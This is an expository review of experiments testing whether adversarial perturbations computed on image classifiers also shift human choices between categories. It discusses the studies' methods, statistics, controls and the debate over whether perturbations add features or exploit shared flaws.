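# Do adversarial images move human choices by adding faint category features?

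## What it means to call a perturbation noise, a feature or a flaw

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, computed to make a classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) give a wrong or chosen answer. The change is usually small, yet it can switch a neural network from one confident answer to another, while a person sees the same object as before and often notices nothing odd. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the phenomenon as a case where human and machine classification can differ sharply.

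Experiments since 2018 have complicated that contrast. When participants must choose between two answers or two images, perturbations computed for networks also shift their choices slightly in the direction the perturbation pushes. Researchers disagree about why. The perturbation may add faint traces of another category, such as fur texture or an edge in an informative place, and people may respond to these as they would to any other evidence. Or human vision may share a defect with the networks. The debate relies on the terms "noise", "feature" and "flaw", which are all ambiguous, and on "imperceptible", which is even more so.

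### From a photograph of a cat to the answer "dog"

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks that take the colour values of an image and return a probability for each category on a fixed list. Most were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them too specific for ordinary people, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". So in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) merged some of these into six everyday categories, including cat and dog. Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, such a network assigns a high probability to "cat" and a low one to "dog".

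Suppose an attacker wants the answer "dog" for that photograph. "Cat" is then the original class and "dog" the target class, and the attack is a targeted one. (An untargeted attack only lowers the probability of "cat" and accepts whatever answer results.) Raising the red value of a single pixel by one step moves the network's probabilities very slightly. The attacker can calculate, for all the pixel values at once, which direction of change raises the probability of "dog"; this set of directions and strengths is the gradient. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a standard search that takes a small step along it, recalculates the gradient for the slightly altered image, and steps again:

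new image = clip( current image + α × sign( gradient of log P(dog | current image) ) )

Here α is the size of the step, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. "Clip" keeps every colour value within ε, the perturbation limit, of its value in the original photograph. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2 means that no red, green or blue value can differ from the original by more than 2.

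A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, and the search can change all of them in a coordinated way, even if each moves only two steps out of 255. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes how small differences can accumulate through a network's many layers until they produce a highly confident misclassification.

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, but there is reason to expect some effect on people because a perturbation computed on one network often works on another with a different architecture or different training images. Attackers improve this transfer by averaging the raw scores of an ensemble of networks and following the gradient of the average, so a change that works on only one network has little effect on the average. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together, and the images misled two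 networks outside the ensemble between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the category and condition.

As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, and this changed those two networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images. The flipped pattern has the same size and nearly the same statistics, so the original's effect depends on how it fits this particular picture of a cat. This doesn't show that the pattern contains a dog, because it could equally be altering the contours and shading that the cat already has.

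Experimenters use forced-choice tasks to test for an effect on people. In one version, the cat image flashes up for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the participant must press "cat" or "dog". In another, two altered copies of the same photograph stay on the screen, and the participant says which looks more like a dog. Both tasks can detect influences far too weak to change what anyone would say about the picture unprompted. In the paired version, at ε = 2, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people chose in line with the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, while a network not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent. An effect on people therefore doesn't rule out a large difference between people and networks. Reznik and colleagues make the related point that images optimised on networks hardened against attack can influence people even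 if people and the networks correspond only in part.

### Three senses of "imperceptible"

A perturbation can be called "undetectable" if people cannot perceive it, and "noise-like" if they can see it but it looks like meaningless noise. It can be called "class-preserving", a term that Elsayed and colleagues use, if it is visible but doesn't change the answer people give when they have time, so that everyone still says "cat". Arguments that shift from one of these meanings to another cause confusion.

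In the usual textbook example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after an undetectable perturbation. The perturbation is smaller than one step of the 0 to 255 scale, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. For larger changes, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged, one picture at a time, whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. They did poorly at ε = 1 and ε = 2, but recognised a majority of the altered images at ε = 4 and more than 80 per cent at ε = 8. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for tampering, so a casual viewer would presumably miss more.

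There is no single value of ε at which changes become visible. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), participants increased a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis covered 42 of them. On a photograph of a cat, people noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, compared with 37 when the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes. A change to all the colours in a small central rectangle became noticeable at 35 steps, and in a much larger rectangle at 12. No measure in the family that includes ε, from counting the altered values to taking the largest single change, fitted what people noticed. ε therefore limits how far the attacker can go but is only a rough guide to what a viewer will see.

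Some researchers check visibility directly. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) limited the total change across the image (an ℓ2 norm of 5, a different measure from ε) and confirmed in a pilot experiment that it was below the threshold at which people detect noise. Perturbations of that size still caused large swings in the output of networks they had fitted to predict human brain activity, while shuffled noise of equal magnitude had little effect. Because these are predictions, they don't yet show how a brain would respond to the same images.

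A strictly undetectable perturbation could not influence anyone. If people pick the copy of a cat picture that was perturbed towards "dog" more often than chance, their visual systems have registered some difference between the copies, even if they would say they saw none. Elsayed and colleagues point out that adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition if "adversarial" implied "imperceptible". A perturbation could still influence people without their being aware of it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, their public account of the later experiments, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between two nearly identical pictures, yet their choices were above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

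People can see a perturbation and still interpret it as noise. Veerabadran and colleagues observe that casual viewers, if they notice the perturbation at all, take it for "irrelevant noise". Yet a pattern that looks like noise can carry information about a category. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for the same photographs on 270 networks. One network's perturbation, viewed alone, resembles static, but the average over all the networks shows outlines, such as that of a shark. People who saw only averaged perturbations from one attack method chose the right label out of 20 in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. The attacks in that test were untargeted, and the outlines belonged to the original class with light and dark reversed. The test therefore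 does not show that the information concerns a new category, or that people can use it before the averaging.

Class-preserving perturbations can be quite large. Elsayed and colleagues chose ε = 32 for their brief-presentation experiment so that the perturbation would be noticeable on the screen but a viewer without a time limit could still recognise the object. Such perturbations preserve the class for most images and viewers, but not all. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, participants made errors on 13.5 per cent of trials with the perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the flipped control. Elsayed and colleagues also show a cat photograph, not part of their experiment, that already looked somewhat like a dog. With the perturbation it resembles a dog even on long inspection, and some of the resemblance is present at ε = 8.

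The ε = 32 cat is imperceptible only in the sense that the perturbation doesn't change people's answer. The ε = 2 images are nearly imperceptible in all three senses, yet they still shift people's choices slightly. Other perturbations look like something in particular, so it would be wrong to call them noise. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a picture of a cat that an attacker altered so that a classifier would label it "computer" even when the image was rotated or rescaled. The altered picture contains shapes that people recognise as computer-like.

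### Four explanations of a shifted choice

If participants answer "dog" more often for the perturbed cat than for the original photograph, the most mundane explanation is that the perturbation degrades the image. Any added pattern may blur or clutter the picture, and a viewer who gets less information about the cat makes more mistakes. With only two buttons, every mistake is a "dog" answer. The flipped control rules out the simplest version of this explanation because it adds as much clutter. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a subtler version against their own first experiment. The unflipped perturbation lines up with the image, so it may obscure exactly the regions that distinguish a cat from a dog.

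A second possibility is that the perturbation changes semantic features, which are properties people can recognise as belonging to a category. It may add features of the target class, such as a hint of a longer muzzle or a different coat, or weaken features of the original class, for example by lowering the contrast at the tips of the ears. Menn and colleagues call the first the generation effect and the second the masking effect. They found the generation effect mainly in targeted attacks, while untargeted attacks usually produced masking. On this account, people who lean towards "dog" are responding sensibly to what the image shows.

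People and networks may also both use real but hard-to-name regularities in how contrast, orientation and texture vary together, which differ between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. Veerabadran and colleagues favour this explanation and call these regularities "higher-order statistics of natural images". *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* (Kramer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea without adversarial perturbations. It used "texforms", images that a texture-synthesis program derives from photographs, preserving some low- and mid-level statistics while making the object unrecognisable. In earlier work, 64 people had sorted such images into animals and objects, scoring 0.396 on average on a scale where chance is 0. Animal against object is a much coarser distinction than cat against dog, so the texforms show that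 such cues exist, but not that perturbations use them.

The remaining explanation is a shared flaw, a processing error that makes both human vision and the networks respond "dog" to patterns that carry no real evidence of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they write of "remarkable similarities between failure cases" of networks and human vision. But in the same paper they also suggest that perturbations that transfer well carry "true feature information", and their data fit both descriptions.

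The explanations predict different results for the cat image. In one test, people see the image briefly and choose between "cat" and "dog". In a more demanding test, they see two versions of the image side by side, one perturbed towards "dog" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looks more like a dog.

| Explanation | Brief look, "cat" or "dog"? | Beside the truck-pushed copy: which is more dog-like? | What the perturbation should turn out to contain |
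|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | More "dog" answers | No consistent preference | Clutter, or interference with the parts that identify a cat |
| Semantic features added | More "dog" answers | The dog-pushed copy | Parts or textures that people recognise as dog-like |
| Semantic features weakened | More "dog" answers | Little or no preference | The cat's own features, reversed |
| Shared image statistics | More "dog" answers | The dog-pushed copy | Patterns without a name that are commoner in real photographs of dogs |
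| Shared flaw | More "dog" answers | The dog-pushed copy | Patterns that are no help in recognising real dogs |

The brief cat-or-dog task does not distinguish between them. The comparison with the truck-pushed copy counts against degradation, but a cat picture is poorly suited to it because cats and dogs have much in common. An attack towards "dog" could remove only the features that distinguish a cat from a dog and leave the fur and legs, while an attack towards "truck" could weaken those as well. The dog-pushed copy would then look more dog-like than the truck-pushed one without having gained any dog features. Experimenters have avoided this problem by using pictures that resemble neither option, such as aeroplanes and omelettes. If people choose "dog" over "cat" more than half the time when shown an aeroplane pushed towards "dog", a loss of cat features cannot be the reason.

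Added features, shared statistics and a shared flaw remain possible explanations, and all three predict the same choices. Telling them apart requires studying the perturbation itself to see whether people can recognise anything in it and whether it predicts the target class in ordinary photographs.

### Where the explanations run into each other

There is no sharp line between semantic features and unnamed statistics, because the difference depends partly on the words viewers have for what they see. Fur is a semantic feature, but it is also a texture, which is a bundle of image statistics. People call it fur at full strength but may not name it at ε = 2. The distinction also blurs as the number of networks changes. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations for their dog-like cat on ensembles of one to ten networks, with ε fixed at 32, and the picture looked markedly less like a dog as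 the ensemble shrank. It would be odd to say that the perturbation used statistics with three networks and features with ten.

Sometimes people can name a cue but it is unclear whether the cue belongs to the category. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, imagines an attack that pushes a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against the sky, so the attack may just make the picture bluer. Everyone can see the blueness, and it is real evidence in a collection of photographs, but it is not part of a plane. Edges are similarly ambiguous. Veerabadran and colleagues found that when people chose between perturbations from two kinds of network, they tended to prefer the one with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16, reliable but weak). An edge may outline a dog's ear, or it may make the picture slightly more animal-like in a way nobody can specify.

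The boundary between statistics and flaws is also less clear than it looks. Buckner compares the patterns that networks exploit with lens flares, the streaks and discs that a bright light produces inside a camera. A flare is an artefact, since nothing in the scene has that shape, but it is good evidence of a strong light near the frame. A pattern can therefore help prediction without belonging to the object. If "flaw" means any response to an artefact, some flaws are useful. The dispute is easier to test if "flaw" means only a response to patterns that carry no evidence for the target class. Under that definition, a network that relies on lens flares is using a real statistic.

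Whether a perturbation is a feature or a flaw doesn't depend on whether anyone can see it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the correct label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans, so a change that looks like nothing to a person may contain a lot of evidence for a label. Nakkiran replied by constructing perturbations that fool a network without containing such evidence. His method pushes one network towards the target class while holding an ensemble of similar networks to the original answer. His perturbations and ordinary ones had the same limit of ε = 8, and both succeeded on the attacked network more than 98 per cent of the time. On a newly trained network, the ordinary perturbations produced the target answer in 52.1 per cent of cases and his in 0.8 per cent.

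Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They train four fresh copies of the attacked network and compare the copies' averaged output for the original and the perturbed image. A score near 1 means that the output changes about as much as it would between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 marks an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to one network. These bugs are fragile. Random cropping, mirroring, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86 per cent of the perturbed images that the researchers built not to transfer, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary perturbed images kept the target label. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to form a continuum.

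They also found that on standard networks the smallest perturbations are often bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit predictive features. Size is therefore a clue to the kind of perturbation, but a weak one for human vision, because a change of the same size can be obvious or hidden depending on where it falls. A pattern can also be visible without being meaningful. Buckner cites printed spectacle frames with a plainly visible pattern that looks like nonsense. The frames led a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

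A bug in this sense cannot explain why people's choices shift, because it fails to transfer even to a retrained copy of the same network. A shared flaw would have to be an error common to many networks and to people, and it would score high on the copies test because the copies would all make the same mistake. Agreement among networks, or between networks and people, is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation contains a real feature of a dog. Stronger evidence would be that the same pattern helps to recognise dogs in unaltered photographs.

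## The experiments in which perturbations shifted human choices

Two papers supply most of the evidence that people respond to small adversarial perturbations. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues flashed single images at participants, with perturbations large enough to see. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues let participants look for as long as they liked and cut the perturbation limit from 32 to between 2 and 16. The two papers don't independently confirm each other, because all seven 2018 authors also worked on the 2023 paper, and its "Experiment 1" is a reanalysis of the 2018 experiment.

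### A cat for 63 milliseconds

People who have time to look at a photograph of a cat rarely call it a dog, so a weak push towards "dog" would not show up in their answers. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made the task harder by showing each image for only a few hundredths of a second. At that speed people make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, and a small extra influence can show up as a few more mistakes. The short exposure also gives feedback in the brain less time to act. Human visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas the attacked networks pass information in one direction only, so limiting feedback should make human processing more like the networks'.

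Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a fast monitor in a dim room. Each trial began with a cross at the centre of the screen. The image, about 15 cm wide, then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. Such masks limit processing of an image after it disappears. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used a single pair of answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Participants had practised on longer displays, with feedback on whether they were right.

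The researchers generated the perturbations using an ensemble of ten networks with six different architectures, and put a layer simulating the retina in front of each network. Human eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so this layer blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, based on measurements of macaque vision and the known distance to the screen. Without the blur, the attack might have relied on fine detail in the corners that participants could not have seen. The blur may have been unnecessary, because Veerabadran and colleagues later found that adding it produced no reliably strong increase in the effect on people.

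The researchers excluded photographs whose category could be guessed from colour or brightness alone, such as pets on large green lawns, which were almost always dogs. They also kept a perturbed cat or dog image only if it fooled all ten networks. The results therefore describe perturbations that work unusually well on networks, and the average perturbation from the same attack might affect people less.

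Participants saw four kinds of picture. Some were unaltered photographs, some had a perturbation towards the incorrect answer at ε = 32, and some had the same perturbation flipped upside down as a control. The rest showed something that was neither of the possible answers, such as an aeroplane in a cat-or-dog session, with a perturbation towards one of the two at ε = 40. Both answers were wrong for these pictures, so the experiment tested which one people chose.

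On the pictures with no correct answer, participants chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. On the pictures with a correct answer, they made more mistakes with the perturbation than with unaltered photographs, which any damage to the image would explain. More tellingly, they also did worse with the perturbation than with its flipped control. The supplement to the preprint, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, gives the number of participants who showed this difference.

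| Answers offered | Participants | Less accurate with the perturbation than with its flipped control | Same comparison, averaged over all trials | Pull towards the target class when both answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 22 | p < 0.001 | Intermediate |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 16 | p = 0.05 | Strongest |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 23 | p < 0.001 | Weakest |

The counts look less decisive than the p-values. A fair coin would come up heads 22 or more times in 35 tosses about 9 per cent of the time, and 16 or more times in 24 about 8 per cent of the time. Only the result for broccoli and cabbage, at 1 per cent, would be convincing by itself. The p-values come from averages over all trials, and one participant might have completed 140 trials while another completed 950. The later analysis by Veerabadran and colleagues helps with this because it used participants'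 error rates. Across the three pairs, they found that the perturbation raised the error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above that of the flipped control (95 per cent confidence interval).

Oddly, the spider-or-snake pair shows the strongest pull when both answers are wrong and the weakest evidence when one is right. That pair had the fewest participants, which partly explains the difference. The tasks also differ, because a perturbation towards "snake" has to compete with a correct answer when the image shows a spider, but not when it shows an aeroplane.

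A picture of a spider became the standard illustration of the effect. After a brief look, four of six participants (67 per cent) called the perturbed picture a snake, compared with one of four (25 per cent) for the unaltered one. None of the 13 people who later saw the perturbed picture for a long time called it a snake. In slides from September 2018, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

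The later untimed experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. About 50 people recruited online did the cat-or-dog task with no time limit, and the gap in error rates between the perturbation and its flipped control was still 4.6 percentage points, near the low end of the range for brief displays. The participants were different and the experiment used only one pair of answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, if the influence worked only through hurried processing, the gap should have shrunk more.

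### Pairs of pictures without a time limit

In the workshop talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) named two limits of the first study. Its perturbations were far larger than networks need, since a network is usually fooled below ε = 8, and it had demonstrated the effect only with brief displays. Both limits arose because people who can clearly see a cat will answer "cat" when asked "cat or dog?"

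The new experiments instead used the paired task, in which participants choose the more cat-like of two copies of one photograph. When both copies show the same omelette, for example, any consistent preference for one must come from the perturbations.

Veerabadran and colleagues ran three versions of this task, here with "cat" as the example:

| | The photograph shows | One copy | The other copy | Participants | Predicted choices above 50 per cent, averaged over all limits |
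|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | A cat | Pushed towards "cat" | Pushed away from "cat" | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Experiment 3 | Something else | Pushed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Experiment 4 | Something else | Pushed towards "cat" | Pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges in the last column are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Experiments 2 and 3 used four target classes (cat, dog, bird and bottle), with about 100 people for each. Experiment 4 used four pairs of classes (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). For the cat and truck pair, for example, each participant alternated between blocks of picking the more cat-like copy and blocks of picking the more truck-like one.

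The perturbations were computed from six networks under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. This favours patterns that survive the differences in screen and viewing distance among people taking part at home. Each participant answered 104 questions. Eight were catch trials with an obvious answer, such as whether an unperturbed dog or a cat was more cat-like. Failing one ended the session in Experiments 2 and 3, and failing two ended it in Experiment 4. The instructions asked people to use their own perceptual judgment, but also told them that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. Some may have tried to guess what a machine would choose, although they had no feedback to learn from.

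In all three experiments, people chose in the predicted direction more often than chance, and this held separately for each of the four classes or pairs in each experiment. The preference grew with the perturbation limit, faster for some classes than for others. It was statistically reliable even at ε = 2 (p = 0.002 in Experiments 2 and 4 and p < 0.001 in Experiment 3, after correction for multiple tests). At that limit in Experiment 4, people made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time, while a network outside the ensemble, given the same kind of two-way choice, made it 85.3 per cent of the time.

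Pairs that had a stronger effect on people also tended to have a stronger effect on networks, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between people's preference for a copy and that of a network outside the ensemble was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4. Even these correlations may partly reflect the size of the perturbations. Each covers 1,536 pairs, apparently from all four perturbation limits, and a larger limit gives the perturbation more influence on both people and networks. A correlation within a single limit would be better evidence that people and networks respond to the same things in the images.

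In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both papers, describes trying the task on a live audience. He showed two copies of a picture at ε = 2, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and saw about 50 per cent more hands go up for the cat copy. That is a 60 to 40 split, far larger than the shift of 2 to 3 points he gives for the experiment at the same ε. However, he used only one pair of pictures, and people in an audience can see how their neighbours vote.

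### How small an effect 52 per cent is

Percentages make people and networks look closer than they are because both figures must fall between 50 and 100. Perception researchers often convert such results into a measure called d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose that each copy of a picture gives the viewer an impression of how cat-like it is, and that this impression varies randomly between looks with a standard deviation of 1. The cat-pushed copy gives a slightly higher impression on average, and d′ is the size of this advantage. The viewer picks whichever copy happens to seem more cat-like. The difference between the two impressions then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two impressions add up. The viewer makes the predicted choice whenever this difference is positive, so

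proportion of predicted choices = Φ( d′ / √2 )

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For a proportion of 0.52, d′/√2 must be about 0.050, which gives a d′ of about 0.07. For 0.853 it must be about 1.05, which gives a d′ of about 1.48. On this scale the perturbation's influence on the network is about twenty times its influence on people. A d′ of 0.07 means that the two sets of impressions overlap almost completely.

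One participant's answers could never reveal an effect this small. If the 96 scored questions were divided evenly among the four limits, each person answered about 24 at ε = 2. Someone guessing would make the predicted choice 12 times on average, compared with 12.5 times at a rate of 52 per cent. The effect was detectable only because 389 people together gave about 9,000 answers.

The d′ values are illustrative. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that inattention pulls the human figure towards 50 per cent. Inattention could not explain the whole difference from the network, however. If people had answered half of the questions without looking, their rate on the other half would have been 54 per cent and their d′ about 0.14, less than a tenth of the network's. The formula also does not fit the network well, because a network ordinarily gives the same answer every time it receives the same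 pair. Its 85.3 per cent therefore reflects differences between pictures rather than noise from one look to the next.

Pooling results across image pairs is the more serious problem. A rate of 52 per cent could arise because every pair influences everyone a little, or because of a rate of 70 per cent on one pair in ten and guessing on the rest. To check whether a few unusual pairs were responsible for the result of Experiment 4, the researchers tested whether the results for individual pairs followed a normal distribution, and in almost all conditions they found no evidence against it. But the totals imply that only about 24 people judged each pair. Chance alone would then scatter the pairs' results with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which could easily hide a minority of effective pairs. In a later comparison of two kinds of network, the researchers found pictures that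 influenced separate groups of participants, some pictures more strongly than others. The true pattern probably lies between a uniform small effect and a few strong ones.

### One perturbed picture on its own

The influence of perturbations is hard to detect when people see a single picture and say what it shows. Veerabadran and colleagues report that participants made relatively few errors in such a task, even at ε = 16. People still recognize an omelette at that perturbation size, even though the perturbations shift their choices between two copies of the picture.

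*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) informally reports contrary evidence from attacks at ε = 8 on a classifier that combines its predictions for an image at several resolutions. An audience at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, agreed with the target label when they saw some of the attacked images and chose from a limited set of categories.

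This was a lecture demonstration using images from attacks that had already succeeded, and the note includes no vote count or comparison with unaltered pictures. The images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. A tiny, blurred picture carries much less evidence for its original class, so a perturbation can outweigh that evidence more easily. The demonstration therefore doesn't contradict the low error rate on 256-pixel photographs, since the same ε can have quite different effects depending on the picture and the network under attack.

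### What the controls exclude and what they leave open

The experiments contain several controls against the possibility that perturbations merely spoil the image. Each deals with a different version of that worry.

The most direct evidence comes from pictures for which both available answers were wrong. Degrading a picture of an aeroplane makes the aeroplane harder to recognise, but gives no reason to answer "dog" instead of "cat". Elsayed explains that a preference for one button cannot produce the result either, because the researchers perturbed equal numbers of pictures towards each answer. Someone who always pressed "cat" would match the target class exactly half the time. The result also cannot come from hidden cat features in the original picture, since an aeroplane has none.

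The shift in choices could also have other explanations. For example, perturbations towards "dog" might differ from those towards "cat" in some simple property, such as coarseness or darkness, that people associate with dogs. The researchers screened their cat and dog photographs for giveaway colours, but this does not rule out such differences between the perturbations.

In the ordinary cat-or-dog trials, the flipped control rules out general clutter but not hidden detail, because only the unflipped perturbation lines up with the cat's ears and muzzle. The untimed experiment gave Veerabadran and colleagues a reason to take hidden detail seriously, because errors remained even though viewers were no longer rushed, and extra time cannot restore detail that the perturbation has covered. They accepted that hidden detail might account for some of the effect in Experiment 1. But the errors could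 also remain if the perturbation had added something dog-like, since that would be just as visible on a long look, so the untimed result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

Experiment 2 also has a weakness. Pushing a cat picture towards "cat" may sharpen it and pushing it away may blur it, and people would find the sharper cat more cat-like. Experiment 3 avoids this problem by using a photograph of something else, with the perturbation mirrored from left to right as a control. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the two sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do.

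Even matched perturbations may not be equally visible once they are added to a picture. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the unflipped copies in Experiment 3 looked more distorted than the mirrored ones. A participant who couldn't tell which omelette was more cat-like might have picked the more distorted one. But the choices in Experiment 3 did not follow perceived distortion. The researchers also found no evidence that people were more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture painted across a plain sky, than to less noticeable ones. These checks make distortion an unlikely explanation, but they do not exclude a visual difference that affects choices without making a picture look distorted.

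Experiment 4 guards against a much wider range of such preferences because it shows the same two pictures with opposite questions. Suppose people prefer the copy with higher contrast and pick it 60 per cent of the time whatever the question. If that is the cat-pushed copy, they will score 60 per cent when looking for the cat and 40 per cent when looking for the truck, which averages to 50. Preferences based on sharpness, brightness, distortion and general attractiveness cancel in the same way. To average above 50 per cent, people must respond differently depending on the category they are looking for. The drawback is that the question can be strange. When asked which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, participants may interpret "more like" in different ways, which adds noise.

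The experiment provides less evidence about how specific the influence is. All four of its pairs contrasted an animal with a manufactured object, so participants might have responded to a general animal quality, such as softer or more irregular contours, rather than to anything specific to cats. A result from Elsayed's talk fits this reading. In an early version of the task, people compared a copy of an image perturbed toward "cat" with a copy perturbed toward "dog", and their choices agreed with the network only slightly and unreliably. He suggested that cats and dogs, as animals, share too many features.

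The 2018 experiment found that perturbations shifted choices towards the targeted animal, both for cats and dogs and for spiders and snakes, but it used brief displays and a perturbation limit of 40. Experiment 3 cannot settle whether this holds at smaller limits, because each participant looked for only one category and the alternative was a mirrored control. The experiments at ε = 16 and below show that people distinguish perturbations towards an animal from perturbations towards an object, but it remains uncertain whether they distinguish perturbations towards different animals.

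Together, the controls make it unlikely that degradation alone shifted people's choices. They do much less to distinguish added category features from a shared flaw, as the flipped control shows. Suppose an omelette has two dark mushrooms on its left side, and the perturbation towards "dog" adds faint shading between them so that they look a little like eyes above a muzzle. Flipping the perturbation but not the image moves the shading away from the mushrooms and onto plain egg on the right, so the omelette loses its slight resemblance to a dog. The feature explanation therefore predicts that flipping will weaken the effect.

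Suppose instead that the shading carries no evidence of a dog, and that both people and networks make an error when such a pattern meets the edge of a dark spot. Flipping the pattern moves it away from the spot, so this explanation also predicts a weaker effect. The other controls do not separate the two explanations either, because both predict the same choices in them.

Mirroring the perturbation might separate the explanations a little if the added feature were a texture such as fur. Mirrored fur is still fur, so the mirrored copy might keep some of its resemblance to a dog. Experiment 3 would then underestimate the effect, because people would be comparing a copy with well-placed fur to a copy with misplaced fur. Neither paper tests this by comparing the mirrored copy with the unaltered photograph. Neither paper includes a control designed to separate features from flaws, which would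 have to keep the perturbation's fit with the photograph while removing any real evidence for the target class.

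## Category features found inside adversarial perturbations

If a perturbation towards "dog" contains something that people recognise as part of a dog, researchers should be able to find it by studying the perturbation. Finding it would favour added features over a shared flaw, which the controls in the human experiments could not do. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a perturbation can contain recognisable fur and still influence people through another part of the pattern.

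### Informal observations of the altered pictures

Elsayed and colleagues noticed four kinds of change in their altered pictures. Some perturbations disrupted the edges of objects, especially with ripples of medium fineness running across the edge. Some strengthened edges by raising the contrast or creating a boundary between two textures. Others changed the texture of a surface, and others altered dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger than elsewhere.

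These changes don't all support the same explanation. Ripples across the outline of a cat's ear weaken an existing cat feature, while a new texture could add a dog feature. Using dark regions makes a perturbation more visible, which is consistent with every explanation. Elsayed and colleagues state that they designed no controlled experiment to find out how the perturbations work, and they don't report how often each kind of change occurred.

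Their picture of the dog-like cat is no better as a test, because readers have to judge the results by eye. The cat looked less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks or left out the retinal blurring, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong benefit from blurring in their experiments.

Two attacks by other researchers had already produced recognisable content. One was the cat with computer-like shapes, and the other was a patch that makes classifiers label a picture "toaster" and that also looks toaster-like to people. The attackers had optimised both images to work from many viewpoints, and Elsayed and colleagues took the result as a clue that perturbations might transfer to people. But a patch replaces part of the picture, so it has far more room to depict a toaster than a perturbation that can change each pixel value by only a few steps.

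### Averaging the perturbations of 270 networks

Menn and colleagues looked for recognisable content more systematically. They suspected that it is hard to see in an ordinary perturbation because gradients are noisy and because any one network has learned only some of the features that identify a category, so its perturbation contains only fragments of them. If the noise and the fragments differ between networks, averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the fragments.

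They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, including sharks, teapots and ambulances. For each photograph they made ten copies with slightly different random noise for each of 270 networks, computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy, and averaged the 2,700 results:

V(x) = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ( x + Nᵢⱼ )

Here x is the photograph, Nᵢⱼ is the random noise in copy j for network i, and Vᵢ is the perturbation computed on that network. The number of networks, m, is 270, and the number of copies, n, is 10.

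The average perturbation showed the object's outline with light and dark reversed. An untargeted attack can mask the object in this way because it lowers the network's score for the correct category. For a small change to the image, the score for "shark" changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change. If contrast between a dark fin and bright water raises that score, the attack can lower it by brightening the fin and darkening the water. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a tree frog with 87.5 per cent confidence. After the researchers subtracted the frog-shaped pattern, it classified the image as an African chameleon with 81 per cent confidence.

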